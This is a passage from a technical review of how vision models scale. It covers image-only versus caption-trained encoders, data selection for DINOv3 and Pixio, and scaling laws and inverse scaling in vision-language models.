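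Gram anchoring did not fully solve this either. With an early copy trained without iBOT, it made patches easier to match in one of the smaller models. In one of the larger models, it made colour and texture easier to recover but did not consistently improve matching. Making models larger therefore does not by itself remove the trade-off described in the blog post, although ImageNet is a small dataset and the results might differ with billions of images.

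### Does generating images teach more?

Geirhos draws a different lesson from the cow and grass example, arguing that the training task should be as hard as possible because models take the easiest route to a low loss. A generator has to draw the cow, the grass, the lighting and the shadows, and any mistake adds to its loss. He thinks video is the best training material because most visual tasks, including those on still images, can be framed as video generation.

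The main evidence comes from tests of Google's Veo 3. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested it on 62 visual tasks, with 12 attempts at each. The researchers gave Veo an image as the first frame and a written instruction, then judged the eight-second video it produced. A language model rewrites Veo's instructions and could in principle have solved the tasks itself. The researchers checked this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve several key tasks from the image alone.

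Later work turned video generators into vision models by training them further on labelled examples. One such model, GenCeption, estimated depth better than the largest available versions of the video encoders V-JEPA and VideoMAE V2 when all three were trained on the same depth data. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) also reports that GenCeption improved with size and matched leading specialist models with 7 to 500 times less training data. These results support Geirhos, but they do not isolate the effect of the objective, because video generators may also have had better data or more compute in pretraining.

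Making a training objective harder helps only if a model can use knowledge of the world to overcome the difficulty. In experiments with Pixio's masks, hiding blocks of 2 × 2 patches instead of single patches raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet by 19 points, but hiding 8 × 8 blocks gave poor results because the missing parts became unpredictable. Predicting an image pixel by pixel is also hard, and Yan and colleagues found that learning this way takes a very large amount of compute.

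Generating and recognising images also call for different training. Chickering and colleagues froze their image generators and tested the features with a linear classifier on ImageNet. For the same compute, the model with the best features for classification was larger and trained on fewer images than the best generator. They estimate that the two optima meet at about 5 × 10²² FLOP and 6 billion parameters, beyond the range they tested. *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) finds that different generation tasks help different kinds of understanding. It pairs each generation task with a question about the same problem. For example, one task is to restore a shuffled picture, and the matching question asks for the order of its pieces in words.

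### The missing common output format

Text also lets one model handle many tasks, an advantage that does not depend on how much the model learns from each example. A translation, a summary and a verdict on a film review are all strings of text, so a model can produce them with the same loss, and a user can request a new task by describing it. Visual answers range from a one-word label to the 262,144 distances in the depth map of a 512 × 512 photograph, and vision researchers have usually built a separate output network and loss for each kind of answer. Labels collected for one task are therefore hard to reuse for another, and a new task often requires a new model.

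In *Unified Law for Visual Tasks (The Four Laws of Computer Vision)*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are about 1,400 vision tasks and 900 language tasks. They say that large language models have unified essentially all of the language tasks, while no single model has done the same for vision. They based their counts on a public catalogue of machine-learning tasks, and many entries in such catalogues are variants of one another. They did not test a language model on all 900 language tasks, and they have a patent pending on their own system for unifying visual tasks. But the contrast between language and vision is widely accepted, and Geirhos makes the same point without counting tasks.

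Researchers first tried to turn every visual answer into text-like tokens. Pix2Seq wrote object-detection boxes as a sequence, Unified-IO put many kinds of input and output into one set of tokens, and Florence-2 extended the approach to a wide range of tasks. Such tokens suit labels and boxes but are awkward for answers with a value at every pixel.

Image generators handle such answers more naturally, because a mask or a depth map is already a kind of picture. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) uses image generation as the shared format for all its tasks. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation*, combine the two formats in one model, SenseNova-Vision:

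- For detection and reading text, the model writes labels and coordinates as text.
- For depth, it draws a greyscale picture in which brightness represents the inverse of distance.
- For segmenting several objects, it first writes a list that gives each object a colour, and then draws the picture in those colours.

Han and colleagues converted existing vision datasets into instructions and answers of these kinds, and started from a model that could already read and generate both text and images. They added no output network for any particular task. SenseNova-Vision could also follow some instructions that were not in its training data, such as those combining an object's category with its colour and position.

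The lack of a common format probably explains much of why vision models handled a narrower range of tasks, since none could take on new tasks from a prompt as GPT-3 did in 2020. It does not explain why gains on ImageNet shrank, because classification already had a simple and stable format. Han and colleagues report results for only one model, so they do not show whether a shared format makes vision models gain more from scale.

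## Does the gap come from the training data?

Image-only models seemed unable to use more parameters largely because of their training data. Until recently, researchers trained most of them on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, where a larger model gains almost nothing. When a team at Meta used two billion web images instead, the models kept improving up to 7 billion parameters. But the extra images helped some abilities far more than others, and several later experiments suggest that choosing images well matters at least as much as having more of them.

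"More data" can refer to amount, diversity or labelling. Amount is either the number of distinct images or the number shown to the model during training, counting repeats. Diversity is how much the images differ from one another, so a million frames from one dashboard camera have very little diversity. Labelling is the information that people or websites have attached to the images, such as categories or captions.

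### Why text came in bulk and images did not

Text needs no labels, so developers could copy it from the web in bulk. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The web also holds billions of pictures, but until about 2020 the best image models learned by predicting labels that someone had to supply. Split into 16-pixel patches at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, ImageNet comes to about 250 million tokens, less than a five-thousandth of Chinchilla's training text. Google's private JFT collection was larger, with 300 million labelled images by 2017 and later about 3 billion.

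Captions offered a way around labelling, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how the collections of captioned images grew. Conceptual Captions has about 3.3 million image-caption pairs. Its makers extracted them from the descriptions that websites attach to pictures and cleaned them heavily. ALIGN skipped most of the cleaning and used hundreds of millions of noisy pairs, and the resulting model rivalled or beat ImageNet-trained models on many tasks. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs. These collections also carry over the web's stereotypes and geographic skew.

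Image-only training needs no labels or captions, so it could have used the whole web from the start, but researchers mostly used ImageNet or larger collections built to resemble it. According to *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the original DINO saw 1.28 million photographs 300 times each, or 384 million in total, while CLIP saw 400 million captioned images 32 times each, or 12.8 billion. Image-only encoders did worse than CLIP when developers connected them to language models. The usual explanation was that they were trained without language, but DINO had also seen about 33 times fewer images than CLIP, counting repeats, and those images were of a different kind.

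### The same two billion images

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* separated the two explanations by giving both methods the same pictures. The experiment, known as Web-SSL, worked like this:

1. Take two billion captioned images from MetaCLIP, a web collection that researchers had assembled for training CLIP models. Cut into 16-pixel patches, they come to about 390 billion tokens, more than Gopher's training text.
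2. Train image-only models on the pictures and CLIP models on the pictures with their captions, at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters. Each model sees each image once.
3. Freeze the image encoder and connect it to Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, through a small adapter network. Train the adapter first, then the adapter and the language model together, on the same instructions and answers for every encoder.
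4. Score the result on 16 visual question answering (VQA) benchmarks, in four groups of four: general questions, questions that need knowledge such as school science, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions about things like spatial arrangement and depth.

The main image-only models used the DINOv2 method, with the same training recipe at every size. The table gives scores in percent.

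| Parameters | Average, image-only | Average, CLIP | Text and charts, image-only | Text and charts, CLIP | Vision-centric, image-only | Vision-centric, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 59.8 | 54.8 |
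| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

CLIP gained about a point up to 3 billion parameters and nothing after that. The image-only models improved with each increase in size and passed CLIP's average score at 5 billion. At every size they beat CLIP on vision-centric questions and trailed it on text and charts by a margin that shrank as they grew.

The exact crossing point is not very reliable. On MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about pictures, the five CLIP models scored 12.7, 20.1, 11.8, 17.9 and 16.8 percent in order of size, which looks like noise. An eight-point swing on one of the 16 benchmarks moves the average by half a point, more than the 0.3 points that separated the two methods at 5 billion parameters. The rise of nearly five points from the smallest image-only model to the largest is much too big and regular to be noise of this kind.

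CLIP more likely stalled because caption matching is a weak objective than because its text encoder stayed at 300 million parameters while the image encoder grew. When the text encoder was enlarged to 1 billion parameters alongside a 2-billion-parameter image encoder, the average score fell slightly, from 53.0 to 52.5.

The team then trained image-only models of 1 to 5 billion parameters on ImageNet alone. Their average scores were 46.4, 46.0, 46.4 and 46.3, so the larger models did no better. These models also processed fewer images in total (300 passes through ImageNet, or 384 million presentations), and a longer run might have helped a little. But the result agrees with *Two Global Crops Suffice*, in which a billion-parameter encoder trained on ImageNet did no better than much smaller ones. Most earlier research on image-only training used ImageNet, so it was very unlikely to find that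 size helps.

### Which abilities improved with more images

In a second set of runs, the team kept the model at 7 billion parameters and increased the number of images it saw. MetaCLIP has only two billion images, so the runs after the second row of this table must have repeated them.

| Images seen | General | Knowledge | Vision-centric | Text and charts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 73.4 | 46.5 | 57.5 | 26.7 | 51.0 |
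| 2 billion | 74.4 | 48.3 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 53.9 |
| 4 billion | 74.7 | 48.2 | 59.0 | 35.6 | 54.4 |
| 8 billion | 74.5 | 48.0 | 59.1 | 39.4 | 55.2 |

Scores on general questions levelled off at about 4 billion images. Scores on knowledge and vision-centric questions levelled off at 2 billion, and the vision-centric score then dropped by about two points. Only the text and chart scores improved throughout, and they account for the whole gain in the average after 2 billion. By 8 billion, the image-only model had caught up with a CLIP model of the same size on text and charts.

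Surprisingly, a model trained without captions got much better at reading text in images. The team attributed this to the writing in web images, such as signs, labels, packaging and diagrams, which a large model can learn to use with enough training. To test this, they used a small vision-language model to sort the two billion images. It found readable text in 50.3 percent of them, and charts, tables or documents in 1.3 percent, or roughly 26 million. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter image-only model on each subset, repeating images until each model had trained on two billion in total, counting repeats.

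This model scored 26.8 on text and charts when trained on all the images, 33.2 when trained only on those that contained text, and 40.4 when trained only on the charts and documents. A CLIP model of the same size trained on everything scored 36.1. So the model learned more about reading from 26 million well-chosen images, seen about 77 times each, than CLIP did from two billion images with captions.

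Training only on images of charts and documents lowered the score on general questions by 2.1 points. At 1 billion parameters, the same training data cut the score on MMVP, a test of small differences between similar pictures, from 37 to 21 percent, while the average barely changed. The 2.6-point gain in the average from the milder filter also seems overstated, because about one point of it comes from MathVista, where that model scored 31.4 percent and nearly every other encoder in the study scored between 10 and 22.

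Gains on the older vision tasks were much weaker. From 1 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier rose from 84.7 to 86.0 percent. The segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 46.6 at 1 billion parameters to 50.6 at 2 billion, then fell to 49.1 at 7 billion. It rose more steadily in a more elaborate test that combined several image scales. Indoor depth error was about the same at 7 billion as at 1 billion.

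Longer training also made some results worse. Between 2 and 8 billion images seen, the 7-billion-parameter model gained half a point on ImageNet, but its segmentation score fell from 49.1 to 42.1 and its depth error rose by 29 percent. Siméoni and colleagues later repaired this loss of local detail in DINOv3. The same extra training made the encoder better at reading, so whether more data helped depends on the test.

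### How free of language were these models?

A VQA score depends on both the vision encoder and the language model that uses its features. Llama-3 had learned from an enormous amount of text before it received any images, and the team then trained it on questions and answers about pictures. A high score shows that the encoder's features contain information a language model can learn to use, but not that the encoder itself connects a picture of a horse with anything like the idea of a horse. The image-only models also saw language, because half of their images, about a billion, contained writing.

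Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested the same family of encoders without any language model. They collected photographs of 143 kinds of object and made images of the objects' written names, in many fonts and sizes and on many backgrounds. They trained a simple classifier on an encoder's features for the photographs and tested it on the images of words, then did the reverse. The classifier succeeds only if the encoder represents the written word "horse" and a photograph of a horse similarly.

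At 1 billion parameters, CLIP had this link, but only in about the last tenth of its layers. The image-only encoders did not have it, although they could recognise both the objects and the words separately. To check that the link depended on meaning, Karki and colleagues paired each of 90 names with a word one letter different, such as "horse" and "house". In CLIP's deepest layers, the right word was closer to the photograph than the wrong one, and the difference grew with depth. The 1-billion-parameter image-only encoders showed no such difference.

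Among image-only encoders, the link first appeared clearly in the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 8 billion images. Increasing model size from 300 million to 2 billion parameters on the same images mainly improved the recognition of letters and word length. Training on text-rich images strengthened the link slightly, but less than the jump to the largest model did. That model had both more parameters and a longer training run, so Karki and colleagues cannot tell which mattered. Something like the meaning of written words did emerge without captions, but it took far more scale than CLIP needed.

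Captions seem to matter most for reading text in pictures and telling similar things apart. Liu and colleagues trained a small CLIP model and a small DINO model on the same 10 million images, with the same network and the same number of passes. The two scored about the same on ImageNet, with 65.8 percent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO. CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7 against 54.1 percent) and better at bird species (52.3 against 43.0). When Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, the scores were nearly identical on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts, but CLIP was better at reading text in pictures (47.5 against 40.0).

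CLIP leads in reading because its captions give it transcription practice that an image-only model doesn't get. Earlier work cited by Karki and colleagues found that about half of CLIP's training images contain writing, and that most of those images have captions that repeat it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues was very small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about training on billions of images. But it suggests that the advantage older comparisons attributed entirely to language came largely from a difference in data.

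The image-only models have not yet overtaken the best encoders trained with captions. After extra training on larger images, the best Web-SSL model scored 59.9 on average at 518 × 518 pixels. Google's SigLIP 2 scored 62.0 at 384 × 384 with far fewer parameters, though it had processed 45 billion captioned images in training, compared with Web-SSL's 8 billion images. The higher resolution raised Web-SSL's text and chart score from 39.4 to 55.1, presumably because small print is hard to read at 224 pixels. This gain was larger than the one from increasing the training images from 1 to 8 billion.

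### Diversity against volume

In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Deva Ramanan claims that learning is driven by the diversity of the data rather than its scale. A million copies of one picture teach no more than a single copy. He argues that large collections work because collecting everything is the easiest way to get variety, and that a small, well-chosen collection could replace them. Ramanan calls the idea provocative and admits that choosing the right data automatically is just as hard a problem. He suggests reinforcement learning as the way forward, because the learner has to collect its own data.

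DINOv3 is a good test because Siméoni and colleagues compared several selections from the same source, about 17 billion public Instagram images. For one selection, an older encoder turned each image into a vector, and an algorithm sorted the vectors into 200 million groups of similar images, then combined those in stages into larger groups, with 25,000 at the top level. Drawing evenly from the groups gave 1.689 billion images in which common subjects no longer crowded out rare ones. The second selection consisted of images retrieved because they resembled those in existing vision datasets. They trained one model on each selection and another on a mixture of the two with public datasets such as ImageNet. Each model trained for 200,000 steps, or about 800 million images. The scores are percentages.

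| Training images | ImageNet (linear classifier) | ObjectNet | Plant and animal species | Finding Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by groups | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to known datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

All four models saw the same number of images, so the differences between them come from how the images were selected. The differences are small on ImageNet and ObjectNet but huge on species and landmarks, which appear rarely in ordinary Instagram posts. The mixture's lead is partly unfair, because training on images that resemble the test sets prepares a model for those tests. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of DINOv2 and DINOv3, and point out that both repeat some benchmark images up to a hundred times as often as others. The group-balanced selection is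 fairer evidence for Ramanan's argument, since the algorithm selected images without any information about the tests.

Yang and colleagues tried a lighter kind of selection for Pixio, their encoder that predicts missing pixels. They found the raw web collection full of product photographs and pages of text. They first trained a model on everything, recorded how badly it reconstructed each image, and kept images with a probability equal to that loss, so that easy pictures such as a shoe on a white background mostly dropped out. A second filter removed pictures with little variety of colour, which are often documents. Every model in their comparison saw 5 billion images in total:

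| Source | Different images | Indoor depth error (metres) | Segmentation (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.3 million | 0.395 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-21K | 13 million | 0.360 | 44.8 |
| YFCC (Flickr photographs) | 99 million | 0.345 | 44.6 |
| Web, unselected | 2 billion | 0.351 | 44.7 |
| Web, selected | up to 2 billion | 0.321 | 46.8 |

Training on two billion unselected web images worked no better than training on 99 million Flickr photographs, and on segmentation no better than training on 13 million carefully sorted images. Selecting among the web images made them the best source on both tasks. The number of images did matter for small collections, since the smallest one gave the worst results even though the model saw each of its images thousands of times.

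Pixio removed pictures of documents from its training data, which suits its focus on depth, segmentation and robotics. Web-SSL made its largest gains in reading text by training only on pictures of documents. A mixture of images that is good for some tasks can be poor for others, so Ramanan's small, well-chosen collection is hard to build for a general model.

The clearest case of a smaller dataset producing a better model comes from satellite images. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* compared small random subsets with the full collections. The full satellite collection had 51 million tiles, many showing the same places in different weather and seasons. A model trained on a random 1.5 percent of the tiles averaged 92.2 percent on satellite classification tests, against 89.1 percent for one trained on all of them. Each training run used 200 million images, counting repeats.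 The advantage held for three model sizes, and also for DINOv2, though it was smaller than with the main training method.

ImageNet showed the opposite pattern. Halving the collection lowered the score by 4.7 points at 100 million images seen, because each photograph shows something different. Collection size made little difference for driving footage from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The best size could also change with the length of training. At 20 million images seen, half of ImageNet was slightly better than all of it.

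These results support only part of Ramanan's claim. They confirm that near-copies add little, but a random subset cannot contain more variety than the collection it came from, so variety cannot explain why the subset did better. The subset may happen to leave out images that are unhelpful for the tests, or repetition may itself be useful, and the experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. Three selection methods, based on balance, variety and picture quality, did about as well as random choice, all scoring within 0.2 points of it at 50 million images seen. All runs used a single random seed, and scoring the same encoders a different way reduced the satellite advantage to less than a point.

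### Does 3D data teach more per example?

Another way to need fewer images is to use data that contains more information about the world. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a blog post from a vision laboratory at Brown University, argues that 3D data, meaning measured shapes and positions, contains more of this information than flat pictures do. The post argues that shape is a physical property that instruments can measure, and that doctors already treat a CT scan as raw data. It is responding to the view of some researchers that 3D is a human-designed way of describing scenes, which large models will learn to do without.

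Its evidence is a comparison of training set sizes. Image generators train on billions of pictures and video generators on millions of hours of footage. DUSt3R and VGGT, which turn photographs directly into 3D scenes, trained on only 8 to 20 million pairs of images and point clouds (sets of measured positions in space). TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, trained on fewer than a million examples, and a model for reading CT scans can be trained on only 150,000.

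Counting examples exaggerates the difference. A point cloud can give a position for every pixel, so one photograph may come with hundreds of thousands of measured positions, while a caption provides a dozen words. The tasks also differ, since TRELLIS makes single objects and an image generator has to handle any scene a user might describe. The post describes the efficiency of 3D data as an empirical observation that needs further quantification, and predicts the largest benefits only if 3D data becomes about as cheap to collect as pictures.

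DUSt3R and VGGT also did not learn from 3D data alone. According to a note in the post, both benefited from earlier training on 2D images. Yang and colleagues trained a similar scene-reconstruction system, MapAnything, on the same six 3D datasets with different image encoders. On indoor scenes it placed 63.3 percent of points accurately with an MAE encoder, 69.0 percent with DINOv3 and 78.8 percent with Pixio. Since the 3D data was the same, the improvement came from the encoders, which had learned from as many as two billion 2D images.

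## Which visual tasks improve when a vision-language model grows?

Vision-language models get better at most visual tasks as they grow, but by very different amounts. Larger models are clearly better at reading text in images, naming objects and answering questions that need school or university knowledge. They improve much less at counting, judging where things are, and recognising the colour or material of small objects. On a few tasks that involve comparing images, some larger models do worse than smaller ones. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these weaker results occur partly because the language model often fails to use visual information it already has, and making it larger only partly fixes that.

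### The two things that can grow

The language model inside a vision-language model receives the image as visual tokens, alongside the question. A developer can enlarge the language model or give it more visual tokens, usually by using larger images. Both require more compute, because processing a prompt takes about 2 × N × T floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters in the language model and T is the number of tokens in the prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore needs about as much compute as one with 2 billion parameters and a prompt of 4,000 tokens.

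Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, studied how to divide such a budget. They fitted this law:

L = e + A/N^a + B/R^b

L is the share of questions that the model gets wrong, R is the number of visual tokens, and e is the error floor. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same formula for pretraining, but with training tokens instead of visual tokens and training loss instead of wrong answers from a finished model. The formula adds the two penalties, so extra visual tokens remove the same amount of error whatever the size of the language model. Earlier laws multiplied the penalties. When Zhao and colleagues fitted such a law to their own results, its squared error was 53 percent higher than the additive law's.

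They tested 26 models from two open families, QwenVL and InternVL, whose language models have between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images. Before each test, they resized the images so that the longer side had between 224 and 2,048 pixels, or 4,096 on one benchmark. The tests produced about 537,000 answers. Larger models in a family may also have a different vision encoder or different training, so the effect of N includes those changes.

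### Questions that stay wrong at every size

Zhao and colleagues tracked each question across every model size in a series and every image size, which produced 19,890 question records. Accuracy averaged above 90 percent in 20.0 percent of the records, between 20 and 90 percent in 49.4 percent, and below 20 percent in 30.7 percent. Only the middle group responded to scale. With other reasonable cut-offs, the lowest group held 25 to 33 percent of the records.

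Guessing among four options gives the right answer 25 percent of the time, so many of the hardest questions must draw models towards one particular wrong answer. Some answer keys may also be wrong, which would produce the same pattern. Scale affected performance on these questions, but in no consistent direction. From the quarter of tests with the least compute to the quarter with the most, the probability of the correct option rose by more than 0.05 in 32 percent of the records and fell by more than 0.05 in 28 percent. Only 8 to 10 percent of records met the stricter test of low accuracy at high compute and almost no response to scale.

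Reasoning questions had a higher average error floor than perception questions, 0.155 against 0.073. Most of the individual fits had floors close to zero. Nearly all of the difference comes from ten fits with floors of 0.20 or more, five of the 15 for reasoning and five of the 25 for perception. Errors can persist in practice even when the floor is near zero. For QwenVL, the typical exponent for visual tokens was 0.17, at which halving the penalty takes 59 times as many tokens.

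The team labelled each question by the skill it needs and the type of scene it shows, then fitted a separate scaling law to each of 33 combinations to find out which kinds of question scale well.

| Skill | Mean error floor | Highest floor for one type of scene |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Identifying objects | 0.044 | 0.18 |
| Spatial relations | 0.213 | 0.58 (people and surveillance) |
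| Reasoning about a scene | 0.228 | 0.78 (aerial and satellite) |
| Counting | 0.250 | 0.54 (vehicles and driving) |
| Recognising attributes | 0.432 | 0.54 (outdoor) |

The broad division into perception and reasoning hides differences between tasks and between scene types. Recognising attributes such as colour is a perception task, yet it has the highest average floor, and its floor was at least 0.30 in all five scene types tested. For scene reasoning, most of the average floor comes from aerial images, and without them it would be about 0.09. The fit showed no benefit from a larger language model on aerial scene reasoning.

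The skill explained 37 percent of the variation between floors, and the type of scene explained 8 percent. When the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled images, skill explained more than scene type about 82 percent of the time, so the ordering is likely but not certain. The researchers inspected the labels by hand, but GPT-4o-mini, a weak labeller, had assigned them from low-detail versions of the images and may have mislabelled some questions about fine detail.

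### Why extra visual tokens help one family more

The InternVL and QwenVL families seemed to respond similarly to a larger language model, with typical exponents of 0.19 and 0.59. For visual tokens, their exponents were 4.66 and 0.17. Taken literally, these exponents imply that doubling the tokens would remove 96 percent of InternVL's token penalty but only 11 percent of QwenVL's.

Most of the contrast comes from how the families prepare images. QwenVL resizes the whole image and merges every four patches into one visual token, so a larger image produces more tokens. As image size increased from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the average number of tokens rose by a factor of 34 to 88, depending on the model series and benchmark. InternVL divides the image into a grid of up to 12 tiles, each 448 pixels wide, and turns every tile into 256 tokens. It chooses the grid mainly by the shape of the image, then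 stretches or shrinks the image to fit, so a small and a large copy of the same photograph usually produce the same number of tokens. Over the same range of sizes, the number of tiles did not change for 70 percent of questions.

InternVL answered more questions correctly when the images were larger, because each tile then contained more real detail. But its token count barely changed, so the fit attributed the whole improvement to tiny changes in that count and produced a very large exponent. Zhao and colleagues checked this on V* Bench, which asks about tiny details in crowded photographs, by replacing the token count with the number of useful pixels each model received. For the three InternVL series, the law then explained 94 to 96 percent of the variation, up from 52 to 59 percent. They caution that the exponents apply to the sizes they tested and are not fixed properties of the two designs.

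One experiment separated the effect of token count from the effect of image detail. It gave InternVL3.5-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, between 1 and 36 tiles per image, using either the original photographs or copies shrunk to 224 pixels and enlarged again. On V* Bench, more tiles raised accuracy from 53.4 to 83.8 percent with the originals, but only from 46.1 to 52.9 percent with the degraded copies. The copies produced as many tokens as the originals, so the difference came from the lost detail.

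Qwen3-VL-8B also improved a lot when it used more tokens on the original images. Between its smallest and largest token counts, it gained 42 points on V* Bench, 30 on HR-Bench and 17 on MME-RealWorld. It gained 10 points on TreeBench, which focuses on reasoning about small objects in cluttered scenes, but that could be chance because the result covers only 100 questions.

With the typical exponents, the study's formula implies that a QwenVL user with ten times the compute should use about 8.8 times as many visual tokens and a language model 1.9 times larger. For InternVL, it implies that almost all the extra compute should go into the language model. The InternVL result depends on the 12-tile limit used in these tests, and neither calculation includes the compute used by the vision encoder.

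### When the larger model does worse

Inverse scaling means that a larger model does worse than a smaller one of the same family on a given task. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for it in 19 models from four families, using 29,386 questions per model from eight benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into its own categories, or subtasks, and compared every pair of models within a family on each subtask. They counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one got right, and recorded inverse scaling when the smaller model was at least five questions ahead on a subtask of at least 20 questions.

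Larger models were still better overall. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Benchmark | 2B | 4B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university exam questions) | 41.6% | 48.7% | 57.0% | 64.2% |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 57.2% | 70.9% | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.9% | 89.5% |
| BLINK (basic visual comparisons) | 54.7% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 68.8% |

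BLINK is the exception to the steady gains. As model size increased from 4 to 235 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.5 points on MMMU but by only 2.4 on BLINK. According to *BabyVision* (2026), people score 95.7 percent on BLINK, whose questions need no specialist knowledge.

Across all the benchmarks, Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases of inverse scaling in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. The rate was 14.4 percent on BLINK, 2.3 percent on MMMU, 1.5 percent on AI2D and 1.3 percent on MathVista.

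The largest reversal by net number of questions came from BLINK's jigsaw subtask, in which the model chooses which of two pieces completes a picture. Guessing would give 50 percent. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 84.0 percent and the 30B version scored 60.0 percent. The 30B model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it has more parameters than the 4B model but uses fewer at a time. However, the 32B model uses all its parameters and scored only 62.0 percent.

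Accuracy on the jigsaw also changed unevenly with size, at 64.7 percent for the 2B model, 84.0 for 4B, 71.3 for 8B and 70.7 for 235B. The 4B model seems unusually good at this subtask, perhaps because of its training. Most of the affected subtasks were similarly uneven. When the researchers compared only the smallest and largest model of each family, the smaller one answered at least five more questions correctly in just 9 of 666 comparisons.

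The team selected the 375 cases from the same data used to test them. Taken one at a time, 133 of the cases would pass the usual test of statistical significance, but with more than 10,000 comparisons, some large differences will appear by chance. After correction for this, only 16 cases remained significant. With the same correction, the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons. It was ahead in 74.8 percent of all comparisons.

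Thirteen subtasks showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, and eight still did after the researchers removed every mixture-of-experts model. BLINK's multi-view reasoning, which asks how the camera moved between photographs, showed it in all four. Coincidence is less likely when the same pattern appears in separately developed families. The reversals still cannot be attributed to size alone, because models in the same family can differ in vision encoder, training data and fine-tuning.

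Saxena and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step. The smaller model's median advantage then fell from eight questions to zero, but 96 of the 375 cases remained. About 42 percent of the BLINK cases persisted, against 8 percent of those on the main MMMU test. The gap narrowed partly because the smaller model lost accuracy, which happened in 251 cases. Written reasoning seems to help more with questions that depend on knowledge or calculation than with those that depend on comparing images.

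### From drawings to children's puzzles

*Vision Language Models are Blind* (2024) drew attention to poor perception in otherwise strong models. It tested them on drawings so simple that context gave almost no clue to the answer. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes some of the tasks, including counting how many times two lines cross, naming a circled letter, following a coloured path on a subway-style map, and judging whether circles overlap.

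Models have become much better at this test. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 87.0 percent, according to its developers' figures quoted by Saxena and colleagues, but the largest version, 235B, scored 80.4 percent. The same developers' report shows scores on CountBench, a counting test, falling as model size increases, from 88.4 percent at 2B to 84.9 at 4B and 80.5 at 8B.

The gap between knowledge and perception has not closed in stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8 percent on MMMU but fell short of people in every category of the children's puzzles in *BabyVision*. MMMU is also a poor measure of vision. *BabyVision* cites an earlier finding that a model could reach 42.9 percent on it without images. A larger language model can therefore score higher on such a test by knowing more, with no improvement in vision.

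A vision-language model may fail a visual question because the encoder lost the necessary detail, because the language model doesn't use what the encoder supplies, or because the language model's expectations override the image. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers have tried to separate them in several recent experiments.

### Detail that never reaches the language model

The experiment with degraded photographs is the clearest evidence that lost detail matters, because extra tokens did little for InternVL3.5-8B once the detail was gone. A larger language model cannot recover a street sign that has become three grey pixels, so it could only guess the answer from the rest of the scene.

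An encoder can also lose information that its training gave it no reason to keep. CLIP, for example, learns from captions that rarely describe spatial relations. But in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue that a strong language model can compensate for some of what CLIP's features lack. They switched off parts of the attention between tokens in three models with CLIP encoders and found that CLIP's features already give the language model meaningful information it can use directly.

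### Information that the model has but does not use

Researchers test for unused information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal features. If the probe finds the right answer but the full model does not, the information was available but unused. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to six visual tasks, such as finding the point in one image that corresponds to a marked point in another. The vision-language models often did no better than chance, although their encoders' features were good enough to solve the tasks.

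Fu and colleagues then probed every layer of the language model. These probes were about as accurate as probes on the encoder, so the information was not lost on its way through the model. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little. The team concluded that the main limit was the language model's ability to interpret visual features.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this happens. They asked two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 images. For a question such as "What is the colour of the traffic light?", their method works like this:

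1. Take the visual tokens that cover the traffic light, at every layer of the language model. These tokens come before the question in the prompt, so they cannot contain hints from it.
2. Convert each token's internal vector into a ranking of all the words in the model's vocabulary.
3. Measure how many competing colour words rank below the correct one, "red".
4. Give the scores from all layers to a small classifier, which decides whether the model has evidence that the light is red. A similar classifier checks that the model has located the object.

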